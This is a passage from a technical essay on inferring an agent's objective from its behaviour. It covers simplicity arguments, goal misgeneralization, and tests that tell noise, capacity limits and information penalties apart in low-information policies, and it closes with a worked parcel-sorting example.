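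### If the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the planner is competent. If we don't know how rational the agent is, the objective is much harder to identify. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that any objective fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They then ask whether preferring the simplest combination of planner and objective would solve the problem.

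There are four short explanations for the agent that always goes right. Its objective may be to reach the right end, and it may plan well. It may have no objective and a planner that would output "right" for any objective. It may get a reward for each move to the right and look only one step ahead. Or its objective may be to avoid the right end, with a planner that always chooses the worst action for that objective.

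Armstrong and Mindermann show that this holds in general. Every combination of planner and objective that fits a policy contains the information needed to produce it, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build the last three kinds of explanation from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. If we reverse both the objective and the planner, the behavior stays the same and the description is hardly longer, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

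They also argue that the combination people would accept as the true account of a human being is far from the simplest. They call this a conjecture and base it on evidence from psychology about how irregular human biases are. The whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true account had a one-digit code.

To infer an agent's objective from its behavior, we need an assumption about its rationality that we can't get from the behavior itself. For a trained program, the natural assumption is that it chooses actions because they serve its objective. Reward during training doesn't establish this, since a program with the opposite objective that always chose the actions that least served it would earn exactly the same reward. Evidence for the assumption would have to come from how the program works internally.

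### Starting from simple objectives

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start with simple objectives and examine which policies they produce, rather than inferring a simple objective from a simple policy. They call a reward function sparse if it is close to zero in all but a few states or transitions, and use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity. Their score for a policy is the probability of getting it by drawing a sparse reward function at random and finding its best policy, divided by the probability of getting it in a less selective way, such as drawing the policy itself at random.

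These probabilities are hard to calculate, so a classifier is trained to predict which way a policy arose. If both ways are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from sparse rewards, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue for telling optimized policies from random ones was how often the policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often.

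Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, with a training signal on one, ten, or all of the word fragments in each text. A classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems correctly ranked models trained on another set by how sparse their training signal had been. This doesn't establish that the models had correspondingly simple objectives. Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary.

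Their score separates the simplicity of an objective from policy information. If we pick one rewarded position in the corridor at random, the right end is as likely as the middle. The policies for reaching them are therefore equally typical of sparse objectives, although the policy for the right end uses 0 bits and the policy for the middle uses 1 bit. However, sparsity is only a rough guide to simplicity. Naming one rewarded position out of 1,001 takes about 10 bits, but a rule that gives each position a reward equal to its number is also short, even though it rewards every position.

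### Does training favor simple objectives?

Many people expect trained networks to have simple objectives because training favors simple functions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes evidence that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, fits simpler functions first, and that randomly chosen parameters are more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. Developers might therefore hope that the simplest fit to imperfect human feedback is the behavior they intended.

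An agent's policy is the function its network computes, so evidence that training favors simple functions is evidence about policies. It applies to objectives only with a further assumption. Suppose the network already contains a world model and a planner. Then K(E) and K(p) in the inequality above are fixed, and a shorter objective lowers the upper bound on the policy's description length. If training favors short descriptions built from these parts, it will favor simple objectives among those that earn the same reward. This is the best argument for expecting simple objectives, but it depends on the network having a separate objective and planner.

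Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied simplicity in reinforcement learning directly. They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which depends on how quickly the set of nearby parameter settings that perform almost as well shrinks as we demand closer performance. An idealized learner that has seen n runs prefers the policy with the lowest value of

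n × regret + λ ln n,

where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. Early on, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. For example, if two policies differ by 200 in λ and by 0.1 in regret, the learner switches to the better one after about 20,000 runs.

Experiments tested this idea on a simulated mouse in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some runs and anywhere in the others. In the main experiment, networks first learned to go up or left with equal probability in every state. They then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329.

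The first of these policies ignores the state, so its policy information is zero. The last policy's is 1.17 bits if all placements of the mouse and cheese are equally frequent and the mouse chooses at random between equally short routes. Yet "go to the cheese" is about as short an objective as "go to the corner." The added complexity comes from responding to the cheese's position, which the environment supplies.

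Nobody has proved that ordinary training behaves like the idealized learner. The coefficient also depends on more than behavior, since it fell gradually near the end of training while the policy hardly changed.

If the cheese is in the corner in every training run, the mouse learns to go to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only during training. Low policy information over all placements of the cheese would indicate that the mouse was ignoring the cheese, which would be a useful warning about the objective it had learned. But going to the corner is no simpler an objective than going to the cheese.

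Whether a policy learns the wrong goal also depends on the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that nearly maximizing average reward can produce this failure, while nearly minimizing worst-case regret cannot. In experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find a policy that nearly minimizes worst-case regret.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that simplicity alone determines what an agent learns to pursue. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about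 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing.

An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to prefer red things or crosses, and both objectives are equally short in English. Shape usually had more influence than color. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Shapes may be simpler than colors for this kind of network, but we can't use the claim that training favors simple objectives to make predictions until we can measure simplicity for the network in advance. The effect of training order would still need a separate explanation.

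### When the inference works

Low policy information is evidence for a simple objective only if simple objectives produce it more often than complicated ones do. Suppose the agent in the corridor is very patient and can also stay where it is. Its objective might reward a single position, chosen at random, or it might give every position a different random reward, which takes about 20,000 bits to describe. In both cases, the agent goes straight to the position with the highest reward and stays there, and every position is equally likely to be that one. The two kinds of objective therefore produce each policy equally often. Measuring policy information can't change the odds between them, so any confidence that the objective is simple has to come from prior beliefs, such as beliefs about training.

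The lamp example is the strongest case for the inference. Suppose there are two buttons with straight wiring, and the objective names one of two lamps for each of the 256 numbers. An agent that always lights the right lamp has a policy information of 0.1 bits or less only if its objective names the same lamp for at least 253 of the numbers. Fewer than one in 10^70 possible objectives do this, and specifying one of them takes about 22 bits, compared with 256 bits for a typical objective. If we observe such a low value, we can safely conclude that the agent's objective is simple.

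The inference works here because each number is a separate one-step problem, the objective alone determines the right button, and all the numbers count equally. We also assumed that the agent chooses the best action, since noise or limited capacity could also lower the mutual information. If the agent has to act over many steps, one feature of a complicated objective, such as the position with the highest reward, can determine its actions in every state. An irregular environment can make the policy more or less detailed than the objective. If some states are rare, the objective can require complicated behavior in them with little effect on the mutual information, which is an average over states.

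Even in the lamp example, the conclusion covers only which lamp the agent prefers for each number. The agent would press the same buttons even if the rewards were 256 irregular amounts. A simple objective doesn't imply a low-information policy either. An agent that lights one lamp for even numbers and the other for odd numbers has a policy information of 1 bit, the highest possible value with two buttons, even though its objective can be stated in a short sentence.

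## Finding out why an agent uses little information

An agent may use little information about the state because its actions are partly random, because it has a capacity limit or pays a penalty for information, or because it can achieve its goal with little information. The low value is evidence about the goal only in the last case. Before looking for a cause, we should rule out measurement errors, such as an imitator network that missed some of the actions' dependence on the state, a state variable that leaves out the agent's memory, or a state distribution dominated by one common state.

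### Why one number cannot decide

Three very different agents can each use about 0.08 bits per decision. Two of them do the earlier task with three equally frequent states, where action 1 is right in states 1 and 2 and action 2 is right in state 3. One is on the reward-complexity frontier and is right 73.1 percent of the time. The other errs at random 32.7 percent of the time in every state, so it barely beats an agent that always takes action 1. The third agent faces 100 equally frequent states, one of which needs a different action from the rest, and never makes a mistake.

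Researchers who study animals have a similar problem explaining undermatching, in which an animal chooses the better of two options less often than that option's share of the rewards. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists three possible causes. The animal may not notice which option is better, it may credit rewards to the wrong choices, or it may choose too randomly.

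Knowing the reward as well doesn't always show why an agent uses little information. In the image task, an agent that is right 70 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly uses 0.643 bits, whether noise or optimal compression causes the errors. The policy is the same in both cases, so we can't identify the cause however much data we collect from this task. We need a task in which some actions are more useful than others, or we need to change the agent's situation and see how it responds.

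### Noise and compression in an asymmetric task

The task with three states and two actions distinguishes a noisy agent from a compressed one. Both agents below choose the correct action 73.1 percent of the time. The noisy agent has the same error rate in every state, while the compressed agent follows the optimal policy for β = 1.

| | Noisy agent | Compressed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right in states 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 94.4% |
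| Right in state 3 | 73.1% | 30.6% |
| Overall frequency of action 1 | 57.7% | 86.1% |
| Policy information | 0.143 bits | 0.078 bits |
| Information in the most probable action for each state | 0.918 bits | 0 bits |

The noisy agent's marginal action entropy is 0.983 bits and its conditional action entropy is 0.840 bits, so its policy complexity is 0.143 bits. An agent on the frontier with the same policy complexity would be right 77.1 percent of the time, which is 4 percentage points higher than the noisy agent's accuracy.

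The errors also differ. For the optimal policy, the formula for π(a|s) implies

ln [π(1|s)/π(2|s)] = ln [P(1)/P(2)] + β[Q(s,1) − Q(s,2)].

The reward difference is +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 3, so averaging the left side over these two states cancels the rewards and leaves only ln [P(1)/P(2)]. For the compressed agent, the left side is 2.82 in state 1 and 0.82 in state 3, so the average is 1.82, which equals ln (0.861/0.139). For the noisy agent, the values are 1 and −1, so the average is 0, although its ln [P(1)/P(2)] is 0.31. Dividing the average by ln [P(1)/P(2)] gives a frequency weight, which is 1 for optimal compression and 0 for uniform noise.

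This test assumes that we know the rewards. A softmax agent with an unusual goal, which slightly preferred action 1 even in state 3, could have the same policy as the compressed agent. We could tell the two agents apart by changing how often the states occur. Suppose state 3 becomes as frequent as the other two states together, so that both actions are equally useful. If the compressed agent has a fixed penalty per bit, it will be right 73.1 percent of the time in every state and use 0.160 bits. If it has a fixed capacity of 0.078 bits, it will be right 66.3 percent of the time in every state. The softmax agent will respond to each state as before.

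Lai and Gershman made this kind of change in their state-frequency task, and the results count against uniform noise.

The most probable action in each state gives a quick check, but only at very low values. Once the compressed agent uses more than 0.174 bits (78.9 percent accuracy), its most probable action is right in all three states, just like the noisy agent's. A value of zero therefore rules out uniform noise around a correct policy, but compression is still possible when the value is high.

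### Raising the stakes

If an agent uses little information because using information takes a lot of effort, larger rewards should make it use more. The table shows the effect of doubling the rewards in the asymmetric task while everything else about each agent stays the same.

| Agent | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, with a fixed error rate | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Noisy, with softmax choice | 0.143 | 0.426 |
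| Fixed capacity | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Fixed information penalty | 0.078 | 0.391 |

Raising the stakes distinguishes a penalty from a fixed capacity, but not from softmax noise, because a softmax agent also becomes more accurate when more is at stake. This test works best together with the frequency weight.

Liu and colleagues found that people use more information when rewards are larger. Lai and Gershman found that average complexity was about the same in the control conditions of their three tasks, and that individual participants' values were correlated across tasks, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.57. These results could reflect a stable limit on how much information each person can use, or each person's willingness to make about the same effort in every task. Lai and Gershman say that their experiment can't separate the two explanations, and suggest checking whether an independent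 measure of working memory predicts policy complexity.

Another way to tell a capacity from a penalty is to compare tasks of different sizes. If the capacity is fixed, the policy information stays constant across tasks and β has to change, whereas a fixed penalty keeps β constant. Gershman and Lai fitted both kinds of model to their patients and controls, and the data strongly favored a constant β. However, these participants' policies had such low complexity that a fixed capacity would require almost the same β for two images as for six, so the experiment was poorly suited to distinguishing the two.

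In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) found that mice reallocated their sensory precision to get more reward when the link between stimuli and rewards changed. This suggests that some of what looks like sensory noise is under the animal's control. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* models an agent that receives a noisy signal about a stimulus and can make it more precise, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The agent chooses the precision beyond which any improvement would add more penalty than reward. It saves information by accepting noise, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is the true cause of its low information use.

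### More time, more training and larger networks

More time helps if the agent needs it to take in information about the state. The experiments with time limits and with gaps between trials don't show whether people are limited by how fast they can process information or by an unwillingness to spend time. For a neural network, the closest equivalent to giving more time is training a larger network with the same penalty. Policy information should rise if the network's size was the limit, and stay about the same if the cause was a penalty or a fixed rate of random actions.

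More training helps if the agent hasn't finished learning. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* reports that choice biases tend to shrink in experiments with extended training, as people get better at the task. So a preference for frequent actions early in training is weak evidence of a lasting limit on how much information the agent can use.

Gershman and Lai's fitted models suggest that two causes can operate together. Patients changed their policies faster and had a lower β than healthy participants, but β was not associated with distance from the frontier. The lower β may therefore explain why patients used less information, and the faster changes may explain why they used it less efficiently. More practice might reduce the inefficiency without making patients use as much information as the healthy group.

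### When compression removes all dependence on the state

An agent can ignore the state even though its goal depends on it. In the asymmetric task, the best policy for β = 0.5 is to always take action 1, which uses 0 bits. An agent whose only goal is to take action 1 would behave the same way, so no record of behavior in this task can distinguish the two agents.

Raising the rewards can show why an agent uses little information, but only if the increase is large enough. The penalized agent will keep ignoring state 3 until the rewards rise by 39 percent, which is equivalent to raising β to the threshold of ln 2. If the rewards double, the agent uses 0.078 bits. An experimenter who raised them by only 20 percent would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the agent didn't care about state 3.

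Under strong compression, an agent should settle on the action that is best on average, but its choices can look random if the optimization stops too early. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that was unsure about the average rewards of three options. The penalty applied to the information its actions carried about its beliefs, not about an observed state. When the penalty was low, the agent chose each option with about the probability it assigned to that option being the best. At a moderate penalty, it always chose the option with the highest expected reward. At a very high penalty, its choices approached a uniform distribution.

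The last result probably comes from the algorithm. Always choosing the option that is best on average requires no information about the state, so an optimal agent would keep doing it however heavily information is penalized. But the program starts with equal probabilities and runs a set number of Blahut-Arimoto rounds, each of which changes the probabilities very little when the penalty is high. In the asymmetric task, likewise, 100 rounds with β = 0.01 raise the probability of action 1 from 50 to only 58 percent, although the optimum is 100 percent.

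### Poor exploration and a different goal

Suppose an agent in the image task has never tried keys 3 and 4. It presses the correct key for images 1 and 2 and chooses at random between keys 1 and 2 for the other images. It is correct half the time and uses 0.5 bits of information. An agent on the frontier would be correct about 65 percent of the time with the same amount.

We can test whether missing actions explain the gap by redrawing the frontier without them. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* does this for people who consider only some of their options. This agent is exactly on the redrawn frontier, so it uses information efficiently but has too few actions to choose from. More training will help only if it makes the agent try the other two keys.

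An agent can also be far from the frontier because we drew the frontier for the wrong goal. If an agent in the asymmetric task always takes action 2, it uses 0 bits and is right 33.3 percent of the time. Uniform noise can't bring accuracy below 50 percent, and a compressed policy would favor action 1, so the agent either has learned badly or is pursuing something else. If it is pursuing something else, larger rewards for the right action won't change its behavior.

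The low-reward condition in Liu and colleagues' study had a milder version of this problem, because participants seemed to value being right as well as earning money.

Economists test whether the cost of using information can explain an agent's choices by checking whether any combination of a utility function, which describes what the agent values, and an information cost would make those choices optimal. One condition is that the agent could not do better by always replacing one of its actions with another. The other is that it could not do better overall by swapping the ways it gathers information between decision problems.

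Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, report that agents built on language models meet both conditions in tasks such as detecting hate speech. An information cost could therefore explain the agents' choices, but it may not be the only explanation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that an agent that values every outcome equally and has no information cost also meets the conditions, whatever it does. Researchers can exclude this trivial solution by requiring the conditions to hold by some margin. Even then, they can work out the agent's information cost only if they know what it values, and vice versa.

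### States the agent normally avoids

An agent may use little information because it avoids situations that require more. We can test this by placing it in those situations. Suppose an agent spends nearly all its time in a corridor but takes the correct turn at every junction where we place it. Then it has learned the more complicated responses but seldom needs them, and neither noise nor a tight capacity limit explains why its mutual information is usually low.

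A wrong turn is harder to interpret. The agent may be repeating its most frequent action to save information, or it may have had too little practice at junctions to learn anything. It may also have a different goal. Training it at the junctions and then retesting it would show whether lack of practice was the problem.

### Causes and tests

The table gives the result that each cause predicts. "Rises" and "no change" refer to policy information.

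| Cause | Position relative to the frontier | Errors | Information in the most probable actions | Higher stakes | More time or a larger network | More training | States it normally avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random action noise | Below, except in symmetric tasks | Spread evenly | High | No change, but rises with softmax | No change | No change | Right action is still the most likely |
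| Capacity limit | On it | Follow P(a) | Low if the limit is tight | No change | Rises | No change | Mostly frequent actions |
| Information penalty | On it | Follow P(a) | Low if the penalty is strong | Rises | No change, unless time is part of the cost | No change | Mostly frequent actions |
| Compression to 0 bits | On it, at 0 bits | Always the same action | 0 | Rises above a threshold if a penalty is the cause | Rises if capacity is the cause | No change | The same action |
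| Goal that needs little information | On it, at maximum reward | Few or none | About equal to policy information | No change | No change | No change | Different actions if the goal requires them |
| Poor exploration | Below | Some actions never occur | Limited by the actions tried | Little change | Little change | Rises if the agent tries new actions | Unpredictable |
| Different goal | Usually below | Consistent, and useful for the other goal | Any value | No change | No change | No change | Actions that suit the other goal |

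Researchers have measured distance from the frontier in people and in mice. In people, they have also tested whether errors follow P(a) and how larger rewards, time limits and practice affect choices. For artificial agents, the closest experiment is Wu and Sims's, which varied the penalty weight instead of the rewards. The tests of the most probable action, of larger networks and of avoided states are proposals that follow from the theory. Anyone who uses them should first try them on agents whose low policy information has a known cause.

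### Working through one agent

Suppose a program sorts three equally common kinds of parcel into two chutes. Kinds A and B belong in chute 1, and kind C belongs in chute 2. The program earns one point for each parcel it sorts correctly. Its designers trained it with MI-SARSA, Wu and Sims's algorithm, but nobody recorded the penalty weight or the softmax temperature. It sorts A and B correctly 77.9 percent of the time and C 67.7 percent of the time. Its policy information is 0.142 bits, almost the same as the noisy agent's in the asymmetric task.

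1. We compare the program with the frontier. Its overall accuracy is 74.5 percent, which requires only 0.099 bits. It is therefore below the frontier, and optimal compression can't be the whole explanation.
2. We look at its most probable actions. It usually sends every kind of parcel to the right chute, so these actions carry 0.918 bits. A goal that doesn't distinguish C from the other kinds would not produce this result.
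3. We calculate the frequency weight. The log ratio of chute 1 to chute 2 is 1.26 for A and B and −0.74 for C, with an average of 0.26. Since ln [P(1)/P(2)] is 0.52, the frequency weight is 0.5, halfway between uniform noise and optimal compression.
4. We change the mix of parcels so that half of them are C. If a penalty and noise are both at work, the program should, after more training, sort every kind correctly 73.1 percent of the time. A softmax program without a penalty that simply cared less about C would still sort A and B better.

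If the program passes the last test, we can estimate the size of each cause. In the formula for MI-SARSA, the frequency weight equals w/(w + τ), where w is the penalty weight and τ is the temperature. Half the difference between the two log ratios equals 1/(w + τ), which is 1 here, so w and τ are both 0.5.

Retraining would confirm this. The program should use 0.426 bits without the penalty, and 0.391 bits with the penalty but almost no softmax noise. Its accuracy should be 88.1 percent in both cases.
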